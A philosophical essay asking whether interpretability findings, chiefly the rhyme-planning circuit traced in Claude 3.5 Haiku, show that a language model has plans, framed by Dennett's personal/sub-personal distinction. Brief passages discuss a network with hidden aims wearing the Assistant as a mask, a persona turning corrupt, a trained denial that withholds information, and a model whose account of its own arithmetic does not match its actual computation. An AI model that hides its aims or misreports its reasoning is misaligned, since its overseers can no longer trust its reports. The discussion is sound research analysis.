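# Personal and sub-personal explanation, and whether mechanisms can show that an AI model has plans

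## Explaining a person and explaining a person's parts

Philosophers of psychology distinguish two ways of explaining what people do. A personal-level explanation appeals to what the person believes, wants, intends or feels. A sub-personal explanation appeals to the person's parts, most often parts of the brain, and to how they work together. Daniel Dennett introduced the terms in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what they separate. The disagreement now matters in practice because researchers can look inside language models, and some of what they find there looks like planning. Whether such a mechanism shows that the model as a whole has a plan depends on how explanations of a whole relate to explanations of its parts.

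Suppose a woman reads her dentist's phone number on an appointment card, puts the card back in her bag and dials. She pressed those digits because she wanted to move her appointment, believed the number would reach the surgery, and remembered it. These are all facts about her. They also make sense of what she did, since calling was reasonable given what she wanted and believed. If she had thought the surgery was closed that day, we would expect her to have waited.

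A psychologist may want to know how she could hold the number in mind at all. The best-known answer is the model of working memory (the short-term holding and handling of information) that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974. The philosopher Zoe Drayson uses it to illustrate sub-personal explanation in her 2024 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though her examples are mental arithmetic and following directions, not remembering a phone number. The model breaks one large capacity into the smaller capacities of several components. A phonological loop stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, a visuo-spatial sketchpad deals with images and positions, and a central executive coordinates the other two and separates relevant from irrelevant information.

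According to Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, spoken words enter the loop directly, but written words enter only when the reader says them silently. The woman therefore has to say the digits on the card silently to herself. Their sounds then fade quickly unless she keeps repeating them. Psychologists dispute whether the passage of time itself causes the fading, and Hitch and colleagues leave that open. Repeating the digits makes little demand on the central executive, so she can look for her phone while she does it.

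The evidence for this division came from experiments in which Baddeley and Hitch had people hold irrelevant material in short-term memory while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists. Performance suffered moderately when the load reached the limit of what people could hold, and little or not at all when it was well below that limit. They concluded that the short-term store was only one part of a larger system. They could also explain why a neurological patient had a very short memory span but no obvious general impairment, by proposing that his loop was damaged and his central executive intact. Such a man might want to call his dentist and know how to use a phone, but forget the number between reading it and dialling it. "He forgot it" is a true personal-level explanation of his failure, but we need to mention the damaged loop to explain why he keeps forgetting.

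A *personal-level explanation* explains what a whole person or agent does in terms of that agent's beliefs, desires, intentions, perceptions or sensations. A *sub-personal explanation* is in terms of the agent's parts or internal organisation. It can still use psychological words, including words we ordinarily use of people, such as "rehearse" and "coordinate". Drayson's *Psychology, personal and subpersonal* gives the example of seeing depth. The visual system finds the matching points in two retinal images, measures the disparity between them and recovers a three-dimensional scene. At a lower level, the explanation is only about neurons firing and uses no psychological words. Both levels of explanation are sub-personal because they describe the person's parts.

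A person's beliefs and desires can be unconscious, so the distinction between personal and sub-personal is not the same as the one between conscious and unconscious, though people sometimes equate them. Most of us believe that oranges are not green without ever having thought about it, and that belief is still ours. Freud ascribed unconscious desires to his patients, not to subsystems in their brains.

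### Levels as layers and levels as ways of explaining

The word "level" has two senses here, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In the first sense, a level is a layer of things that make up the things in the layer above. Particles make up molecules, which make up cells, which make up organisms. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, has something like this in mind when he writes of personal and subpersonal "levels of reality", and he argues that the personal one does not exist. In the second sense, a level is a way of describing things. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines it as a system of concepts and categories for describing or explaining the world. Beliefs and desires belong to one such system, and fields and forces to another.

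The two senses come apart for at least two reasons. One is that things do not sort neatly into layers. List takes up Jaegwon Kim's example of a slab of marble, which is hardly a higher sort of entity than the smaller pieces of marble that compose it. An organism or a computer raises a further difficulty, since it has physical properties as well as biological or computational ones, and there is no single layer to which it belongs. The woman at the phone weighs sixty kilos, is digesting her lunch and wants to speak to her dentist. Physics, physiology and everyday psychology each describe her, and she does not move up or down between descriptions. (List does keep a place for levels of reality, but he builds them from facts and not from things.)

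The other reason is that two ways of explaining may pick out the same state. Suppose that remembering a phone number is having a certain trace in the phonological loop. "She remembers the number" and "the loop holds the number" would then be a personal and a sub-personal description of a single state. Some philosophers hold views of this kind, which are coherent even if they are false. Dänzer's *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) takes this possibility from Drayson and uses it to show that a distinction between kinds of description does not imply a distinction between kinds of state. Drayson compares this to physics, where statistical mechanics and classical mechanics can both describe the same system.

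Dennett's terms distinguish two kinds of explanation, and someone can accept both without having decided how many kinds of thing there are. If we think of the personal and sub-personal levels as ways of explaining, a mechanism inside a program might or might not be what we refer to when we talk about the program's plan, and we need an argument either way. Thinking of the levels as layers can lead us to dismiss the mechanism without an argument, only because it seems to be in the wrong layer.

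Some philosophers use "person" to mean a rational, reflective being whom we can hold responsible for what it does, and on that usage infants, animals and computers have no personal level. Most cognitive scientists, as Drayson observes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, use the word for any individual or cognitive system, and will ascribe personality traits to a rat or linguistic competence to an artificial intelligence. In this wider sense, "personal" means "of the whole agent", so a personal-level explanation of a rat's behaviour is about the rat rather than its hippocampus. Asking for such an explanation of a rat or a machine does not assume that it is a person in the narrower sense.

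### The interface problem

We now have two explanations of one phone call: the woman remembered the number, and the loop held the digits. It would be very odd if the two were unrelated. The philosopher José Bermúdez calls the question of how they fit together the *interface problem*. *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (Jurjako 2025) quotes his statement of the problem, which is to explain how the commonsense psychology we all use every day relates to "the levels of explanation lower down in the hierarchy".

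One answer, suggested by the working-memory model, is decomposition. On this view, her capacity to remember the number is the joint product of simpler capacities, which are in turn the product of still simpler ones, down to neurons. Jerry Fodor's answer was closer to mirroring. He took thinking to consist of operations on inner symbols, so the steps of a person's reasoning would have counterparts in the steps of a computation. A third answer skips the intermediate stage and treats the beliefs and desires of everyday psychology as large-scale patterns that emerge from the activity of neurons. Some philosophers expect no scientific answer, because they think an explanation that gives the woman's reasons shows that her act was reasonable, and no description of mechanism does that.

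The interface problem is different from the mind-body problem, which asks what minds are and whether they could exist without anything physical. One could be certain that the woman is entirely physical and still not know how a theory of the phonological loop bears on the fact that she wanted to move her appointment. Philosophers disagree about who faces the interface problem. Drayson argues that it arises only for those who understand the personal/sub-personal distinction as she does, in terms of wholes and parts. An extended abstract, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), replies that the opposing camps share a neutral understanding of the distinction and offer rival answers to one question. The neutral understanding is the more useful starting point, if only because it lets us state the question about machines without first taking a side.

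### Plans, mechanisms and three strengths of support

In ordinary psychology, a person has an intention once she has settled on doing something. She can want to ring the dentist and also want to put it off without being confused, but she is confused if she intends both to ring at nine and not to ring at nine. An intention also governs what she does next, so she looks for the number, keeps nine o'clock free and tries again if the line is engaged. A plan is an intention with at least some of the steps filled in. A *personal-level plan* is a plan or intention that we ascribe to the whole agent, as in "she intends to leave at six".

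Intentions are hard to infer from movements. In Jurjako's example, someone can transfer money with a hand gesture, a spoken command or some other movement. These movements may have nothing in common except that each transfers the money. We group them because we suppose that the agent wanted to settle a debt, believed that the transfer would settle it, and chose a suitable means.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text so far. Each step produces a pattern of activity across a very large number of numerical units. Researchers who look for mechanisms record these patterns over many texts and search them for *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that researchers interpret as standing for something, such as a word. Because the interpretation could be wrong, they test it by suppressing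 or strengthening the feature, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the interpretation is right. A *circuit* is a set of features and the causal links between them that together produce part of what the model writes. Researchers find circuits by tracing how features affect one another and the output. Baddeley and Hitch used similar reasoning when they disturbed one component and observed the effect on the rest.

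A *planning mechanism*, as the term is used here, is an internal process that represents a later outcome and shapes earlier steps to reach it. Researchers report one in a language model that writes rhymed verse, where a feature for the rhyme word is active before the model writes the line that ends with it. The term leaves open whether the whole system plans, and it doesn't explain how the process works. Hitch and colleagues concede that their central executive, about which they at first had little to say, could be criticised as merely a name for a little man in the head. Explaining a planning mechanism likewise requires an account of what represents what and what causes what.

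The phone example helps show what such a finding could do for the claim that the model has a plan. Suppose a neuroscientist can tell from recordings of the woman's brain that her phonological loop is rehearsing the dentist's number. It follows that she remembers the number if we also assume that anyone whose loop is rehearsing a number remembers it for as long as the rehearsal lasts. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't come from the recording. The recording alone also does not settle whether she intends to ring, since she might be a volunteer in a memory experiment, repeating digits that mean nothing to her. But it is some evidence that she does, because people who are about to ring a number rehearse it far more often than people who are not.

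A mechanistic finding might therefore support the claim that a system has a plan in any of three ways:

- It might establish the claim unaided, so that nobody who accepts the finding could consistently deny the plan.
- It might establish the claim given a *bridging premise*, which is a claim that whenever a mechanism has certain properties, the whole system has a certain mental state.
- It might merely count as evidence, and make the plan more probable than it was before.

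A finding *directly establishes* a plan if it shows on its own that the system has one. This is a demanding standard, and most of the controversy is about whether any finding meets it. To count as evidence, a finding need only be more likely if the system has a plan than if it has none. That is compatible with any number of exceptions, whereas a single system with the mechanism but not the mental state would refute a bridging premise of the kind just defined.

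In *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014), Drayson pointed out that Dennett's distinction doesn't specify how the two kinds of explanation are related, so anyone who wants to link them needs further claims. Fodor's theory contains such a claim. Drayson's *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012) quotes Fodor's proposal that to have a belief, a desire or a similar attitude is to be "in some computational relation to an internal representation". If Fodor is right, researchers who find the representation, and find the system in the right relation to it, have found the attitude. They would still have to say which relation makes a representation an intention, since a system may also represent an outcome that it expects, fears or is merely describing.

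With human beings, we seldom notice that we rely on bridging premises of this sort. We already know that people have intentions, and we have long experience of matching what goes on in their brains with what they say and do. But whether a language model has intentions is the question in dispute. Defining "plan" so broadly that any system with a planning mechanism has one does not settle it. The definition then includes the bridging premise, so those who doubt the premise will have the same reasons to reject the definition.

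## A planning mechanism found in a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. For the rhyming case, they gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely continuation at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

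The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first and also make sense. A writer could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, but by then there may be no rhyming word that fits. Or the writer could pick the last word first and compose a line that leads up to it. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, so the researchers guessed that the model would improvise.

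### The rhyme experiment

Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced backwards to find which features had contributed to it. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the line break after "grab it" is its own token. Many of the important features were active on that line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features on "it" activated others for the rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these candidates then strengthened others at the end of the second line that make the model write the word.

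The researchers tested this hypothesized chain by interfering with the model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also went through the tokens one at a time, suppressing both candidates and strengthening a feature for "green" that they had found while studying another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

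The results so far don't show whether the stored word affects the words before it. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of "like", in the middle of the line. They found that the same "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and so helped to produce the simile that "rabbit" completes. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

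In a further test, the researchers interfered with the model as it rewrote whole lines, drawing 500 samples for each experiment, and the structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line had ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines are sensible English and lead up to the injected word, even though neither rhymes with "light".

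The 70% measures how often the researchers could impose an ending, not how often the model has an ending of its own in advance. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always have an ending in advance.

### How circuit tracing works

The model has many layers, each of which adds to a running record of numbers at every token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and layers called multi-layer perceptrons process it within a position. A perceptron's individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to stand in for the perceptrons.

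The transcoder takes the running record at each layer and turns it into the activity of up to 30 million features for Haiku. It then uses this activity to approximate the perceptrons' output. Training penalises the squared difference between the approximation and the real output, and it also penalises feature activity. The second penalty keeps all but a hundred or so features at zero at each position in a text. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "rabbit".

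To study one prompt, they build a *local replacement model*. It uses the transcoder's features in place of the perceptrons, adds a correction wherever the reconstruction was wrong, and copies the original model's attention patterns without change. The output then matches the original exactly. Because the attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

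The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects on it. Drawing all these effects as arrows gives a graph with far too many parts to read, so the researchers prune it. With their usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and these still account for about 80% of the behaviour. The researchers also group similar features by hand. The simple chain from "it" to "rabbit" results from this pruning and grouping.

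The replacement can mislead in several ways. Because it copies the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. This gap also matters for the couplet, since something has to carry "rabbit" from the line break to the words that follow. The corrections are a further problem, because they influence other parts of the graph but nobody can interpret them. And since the graph includes only active features, it can miss a feature whose *absence* made the difference.

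The corrected model may also be unfaithful to the original, because the corrections guarantee that it gives the same answer but not that it computes the answer by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew over the layers after that. Without corrections, the models match much less closely. In a small 18-layer test model, the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, from which the researchers had excluded easy ones.

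For these reasons the case for a planning mechanism rests mainly on the interventions, which Lindsey and colleagues carried out on Haiku itself. These also have limits. The researchers usually changed several features together, often beyond their natural range, and used whichever layer gave the largest effect. Forcing "green" into a poem shows that the model *can* build a line around a word supplied at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of what the model was already doing, because that feature was active without intervention. But the researchers chose this example, and they say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that they present their successes.

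### What later work found in other models

Other researchers have since looked for planning in models whose internals are public, with mixed results. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It answered with a line that rhymes, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". But features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion ("had to grab"). As far as they could tell, Gemma had improvised. A good couplet is therefore poor evidence of a planning mechanism, since a model can write one without such a mechanism.

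Nainani and colleagues count a model as planning for a later word if a feature at an earlier position points to that word and suppressing the feature has three effects. It must change the next token, change at least one of the words in between, and remove the later word from the output. They applied this test to 60 short programming tasks that the same Gemma model could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they could not classify the rest. One planning case was a task to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for the later "1", the index of that element, was already affecting a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the sorting rule.

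Their test may be too weak. Suppressing a feature could disrupt the text and so change the words in between, even if those words had not been preparing for a later one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard by distinguishing two kinds of planning. *Forward planning* requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular word later on. *Backward planning* requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that prepares for that word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the representation of "Austin" would not help cause it to write "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital.

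Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest model usually chose "an" when it was needed, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When the researchers set these features to zero, the model did worse on the cases that needed "an", so this is backward planning over a distance of one word.

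The result for couplets was different. The 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but when it began the second line there was little sign of how the line would end. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the rhyming sound. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering the features for that sound at the end of the first line, with about 40% success in the larger models. This also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But when they removed the last word from these altered lines, the lines led to the new rhyme no more readily than the original lines did. So even when an intervention changes the words in the middle of a line, those changes may not help set up the rhyme.

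This raises the standard for the Haiku study as well. Besides a change in the middle of the line, Lindsey and colleagues traced a route from "rabbit" to "like", and the rewritten lines read as if they were leading up to their last words. I put more weight on the route than on how the lines read, since a fluent model can make almost any ending sound prepared.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether the coming rhyme can be read from a model's activity at the line break and whether the model uses it there. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyme from that activity. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the probes did much better at the line break than at later positions. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a run on a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line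 switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time (with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it hardly ever did. These two models had the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, and relied instead on the last word of the first line. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

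Even the positive result in Gemma is weaker than the result in Haiku, because Ma and Rui changed the sound of the rhyme, and a model can carry a sound forward without having settled on a word. Most open models seem not to do even this at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activity, and could change the rhyme in many models. According to Ma and Rui, though, in most of those up to 30 billion parameters, steering again worked at the last word of the first line. So not every model that rhymes well has the mechanism found in Haiku, and we cannot assume that later Claude models have kept it without testing each one.

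### Four statements about the couplet

Suppose that Lindsey and colleagues are right about Haiku. There are then at least four things that someone might say about the couplet:

1. The feature for "rabbit" is active at the end of the first line.
2. The circuit selects a rhyme word and builds the line towards it.
3. The model plans the line.
4. Claude intends to end the line with "rabbit".

People easily switch from one of the four to another. Lindsey and colleagues describe features and their effects, and then write of Claude "forming internally generated plans for its future outputs". Anthropic, in an account for general readers, asks "Does Claude plan its rhymes?" and a few sentences later describes what "the model" had to do. Such switching is harmless in ordinary conversation, but it matters here because the evidence is much better for some of the four than for others.

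Statement 1 reports a measurement and an interpretation of what the feature stands for. The interpretation is reasonable but inexact. One of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues print among their successful "rabbit" injections ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal at least as much as for the word. Nothing about the feature itself marks it as part of a plan. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, and Hanna and Ameisen found that their "accountant" feature seemed to represent only the word. The "rabbit" feature could also be active while a model reads about rabbits in a gardening manual, so it is interesting in the couplet because of its later effects.

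Statement 2 is about what it goes on to do, and the interventions test this statement. The results from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show why a test is necessary. In those models, information about the rhyme was present at the line break but had almost no effect from that position. In Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" changed both the ending and the words leading up to it, which is good evidence for a planning mechanism.

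The word "selects" slightly overstates what the experiment shows. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and both had some influence on the ending, so the choice may not have been final at that point. "Rabbit" may have started with an advantage that became decisive as the line went on, because "habit" is unlikely after "His hunger was like a starving". If so, the circuit does select a word, but gradually over the course of the line.

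None of these experiments tests statement 3 separately from statement 2. To do that, we would need to know what else must be true of a model that plans, besides having a circuit of this kind, and then look for it. The definitions in the follow-up work do not help, because under them a model plans whenever it contains a suitable representation with suitable effects. This is a sensible way to sort mechanisms, and Nainani and colleagues say they do not regard their definition as complete. But such a definition only assumes the bridging premise needed to get from statement 2 to statement 3.

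Statement 4 goes further because it ascribes an intention to someone with a name. Lindsey and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about simply asking Claude whether it is true. When they asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their tracing instead showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model had learned to explain addition as people do, which is a different skill from adding. If Claude told us that it had chosen "rabbit" first, or denied it, its report might be equally unconnected to the mechanism.

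### Who or what would be planning?

One of the 25 poems began "There once was a bot named Claude". With "rabbit" injected, the next line was "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". The bot in the poem obviously didn't plan that line, but it shares the name "Claude" with the product that wrote it. The term "the model" is hardly more precise.

"The model" could mean the trained network, which is a fixed set of numerical weights. Anthropic runs the same weights for many users at once, and processing a line about a carrot does not change them. If the network itself intended to end a line with "rabbit", it would have countless other intentions at the same moment, including intentions to end other users' couplets with "habit" after the same first line. We could try to make sense of this by treating each intention as relative to a particular text, but it is simpler to say that the network has a standing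 ability to produce such lines, much as a sleeping poet still has the ability to write sonnets.

We could also mean one running conversation, which is a particular text together with the network's activity as it reads and extends that text. The "rabbit" feature is active in the conversation, not in the weights, so a conversation is a better candidate than the network for having *this* plan. If we take statement 3 to be about the conversation, the plan and the mechanism at least occur in the same place. But a conversation is an odd sort of agent, because it starts with the prompt, ends with the text, and can branch. When researchers sample 500 continuations of one first line, all of them share the same activity at the line break, and we would have to decide whether they share one plan or each have their own.

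The third candidate is the assistant character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that people mainly deal with this character when they talk to an AI assistant. (Lindsey and Olah also worked on the rhyme study.) On their account, a network learns in pre-training to predict an enormous range of human writing, which it cannot do well without modelling the people in it. In one of their examples, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. The network thus learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Post-training then refines one of them, a helpful character called the Assistant, and the network writes the Assistant's side of each conversation.

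On this view, the Assistant is a different kind of thing from the network that writes it. Marks and colleagues think that it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network, but that it makes sense to ascribe them to the Assistant, as it does for David. They also use "Claude" to name the Assistant. If we follow them, statements 3 and 4 are about different subjects, and either could be true without the other.

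A novelist may decide in advance that a butler's last speech will end with the word "rabbit", although the butler has decided no such thing. Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility for AI, in which the network writes the Assistant into a story where it is helpful at first and becomes corrupt later. The Assistant in such a story does not intend to become corrupt, and if anyone intends that, it is the implied author.

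They make the same point about deception, using the example of a network that can simulate two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system withholds information it could have given, but no character in it is lying.

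How much statements 3 and 4 differ depends on where the agency in an AI assistant lies. Marks and colleagues set out a range of answers. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask (researchers call this the *shoggoth* view, after a monster from horror fiction). The network might then plan a line that the Assistant merely recites. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs and, like the laws of physics, has no plans. Any intention to end with "rabbit" would then be the Assistant's. Between these extremes, the network might contain a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate and could pursue limited aims that none of the characters has. There might also be a further character who plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. Someone who thinks of AI systems as shallow pattern-matchers will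 reject the whole range and treat statements 3 and 4 as loose ways of repeating statement 2.

Marks and colleagues do not choose between these answers, and the rhyme experiment cannot show which is right. A circuit that selects "rabbit" and steers the line towards it could serve a scheming network or a character who likes rabbits equally well, and presumably any other character to whom the network gives a couplet.

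Statement 4 faces a more specific difficulty. The prompt printed by Lindsey and colleagues is only a heading and a line of verse, with no user asking for a poem and no assistant answering. If the persona selection model is right, the second line need not be in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues found that trained assistants, when given text outside the usual dialogue format, mostly continue it as a plain text predictor would. One Claude model, given a request for a poem about cats without the dialogue format, treated it as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. The rabbit line could likewise be in the voice of an anonymous writer of light verse. To support statement 4, researchers would at least have to repeat the experiment in a conversation with the Assistant and find out whether the choice of ending depends on anything the Assistant wants.

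The missing dialogue does not rule out the Assistant, though. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks it had to do, one it liked and one it disliked. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It gave an 88% probability to the side that meant the task it liked and 1% to the other. The effect held across many variations, whereas the same network before post-training was usually close to even. Something like the Assistant's preferences had affected a sentence written as the user, and they could have affected a couplet in the same way.

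## How Dennett drew the distinction in 1969

In the 1950s, Ullin Place and Herbert Feigl argued that mental states are states of the brain. On their view, a toothache is an event in the nervous system, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Many philosophers accepted this view because the only alternative seemed to be dualism, the view that minds are non-physical. If a toothache is not a thing in the brain, it seems that it must be a further, non-physical thing, and few philosophers wanted to accept that such things exist.

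In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the book that introduced the personal and sub-personal levels, Dennett set out to show how we could deny that mental states are identical to brain states without becoming dualists. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, describes Dennett's central claim as one about explanation. On this view, toothaches belong in one kind of explanation and brain states in another, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are the same thing.

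Part of Dennett's argument concerned words he called non-referential, such as "sake" and "voice". It can be true that we did something for a friend's sake, but nobody wonders whether sakes are made of matter. *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, 2015) describes his test, under which a non-referential word works only in certain contexts and cannot properly appear in a statement of identity. It would be absurd to say that my sake is identical with part of my body or with something non-physical. Dennett suspected that many mental words, and perhaps all, are like this.

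"She has a toothache" is still true or false, and Dennett wanted science to explain what makes it so. Roth (2015), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, quotes a passage in which Dennett says that this requires at least stating, in scientific terms, the necessary and sufficient conditions for the truth of mental sentences. A neuroscientist would then have to say how a woman with a toothache differs from one without, but would not have to find an item that the word "toothache" refers to. If we treat planning in the same way, we need to know under what conditions it is true that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the line of its couplet, but we don't need to find a thing inside the model that is its plan.

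Hornsby, who defends Dennett's early position, expects many readers to object to the argument about words on the grounds that a single item can play a part in two kinds of explanation. If they are right, the two kinds of explanation remain distinct, but Dennett needs another reason to call the identification senseless.

### What Dennett took from Ryle and Wittgenstein

Dennett wrote the thesis behind the book at Oxford, under Gilbert Ryle. Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein both held that philosophers misunderstand certain questions about people and try to answer them by describing inner machinery. Hornsby gives the example of asking how a woman moves her hand when she wants to, and suggests that the right answer is "She just can". Physiologists can tell us a lot about nerves and muscles, but they are answering a different question. Explanations of what people do end sooner than we expect, and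 describing the underlying mechanisms does not continue them. Dennett acknowledged that his distinction was already implicit in Ryle's and Wittgenstein's work.

Unlike their followers, Dennett was interested in the brain. In a foreword to the collection edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, he recalls a student discussion about what to say of someone who tries to raise an arm that has gone numb. It seemed obvious to him that something in the brain must amount to trying, and that it might help to find out what scientists knew about it. The others stared at him. He thought their approach was like trying to learn all about horses by studying how ordinary people use the word "horse". He also says he came to the distinction by trying to work out what Ryle was doing "and how he could get away with it".

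The distinction let Dennett agree with Ryle that an explanation of what a person does can be complete in its own terms, and still study neurons. But it left open the question of how the two inquiries fit together. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* discusses three passages in the book, on pain, reasons and awareness, and finds a different answer in each.

### Pain

Suppose the woman who rang her dentist has a toothache and presses a hand to her jaw because it hurts. Dennett writes of such cases (pp. 93–94) that once we have said she is in pain, she knows where it hurts and this made her react, we have said all we can in personal terms. We could also describe the nerves that carry signals from the tooth and those that drive the muscles of her arm, but then, he writes, "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well".

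This claim is stronger than saying that the neural account leaves something out. Hornsby contrasts a person in pain with a gas. The gas laws relate a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature, and the theory of molecules in motion explains the same behaviour at a lower level. On her reading of Dennett, no lower-level theory does this for a person in pain. One reason is that severe pain compels us to act, and this compulsion differs from the necessity of a law of nature. We might be able to deduce from physiological laws that the woman's arm will move, but the deduction would not include the fact that she could hardly bear the pain.

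If planning is like pain, researchers who trace the "rabbit" circuit are no longer explaining planning. They have good evidence for statement 2, that the circuit selects a rhyme word and builds the line towards it. But statement 3 is that the model plans the line, and on this view no amount of detail about the circuit would explain what that means or show that it is true. The circuit could still be evidence that the model plans. Pains go with characteristic nerve activity, so a doctor who observes that activity has some reason to think that the patient is in pain. But we know about this correlation because patients can tell us when they hurt, and we have no comparable record of which models plan.

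Unlike a toothache, a plan is about something, namely what the planner intends to do, and we can ask her why she adopted it. So Dennett could have been right about pain and wrong to extend the point to plans. There is some evidence that he did extend it, since he includes intentions when he writes later in the book (p. 164) that only personal-level explanations are in terms of "the needs, desires, intentions and beliefs of an actor in an environment". He also mentions an environment, and the only one Haiku has while it writes a couplet is the text so far.

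### Reasons

Suppose a man leaves a party at ten. He has an early train to catch, and he is also bored. Either would be a good reason to leave, but perhaps he would have stayed if he had no train to catch. We would then say that the train was his real reason. Since both reasons make equally good sense of his leaving, we need an account of what makes this true.

Dennett's account (p. 163) is causal. Information-processing events in the man's brain cause him to leave, and they include what Dennett, describing his own case, calls "an event with the content of my real reason". The train was the man's real reason if the event with the content that his train is early helped to cause his departure and his boredom did not. This account is far from abandoning the subject, and *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* compares it with Fodor's theory of inner symbols.

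This passage is much more favourable to the rhyme experiment. We might say that Haiku wrote "like" to lead up to "rabbit", and "rabbit" because it rhymes with "grab it". Each of these reasons corresponds to a cause that Lindsey and colleagues traced. We could not explain the middle of Gemma-2-2B's line this way, because that model seems to have improvised its rhyme.

But Dennett is explaining which reason is the real one when someone acts for a reason. He does not say that anything whose behavior has a contentful event among its causes is acting for a reason. Roth makes a related point about the book. Even if computational descriptions justify us in ascribing content to events in the brain, the same content need not belong to the person. The woman's visual system measures the disparity between her two retinal images, but she has no opinion about retinal disparity. Similarly, "rabbit" could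 be the content of an event in the circuit without the model having it in mind. To get from statement 2 to statement 3, we must assume that the model is the kind of thing that acts for reasons. We could then learn from the experiment what its plan was.

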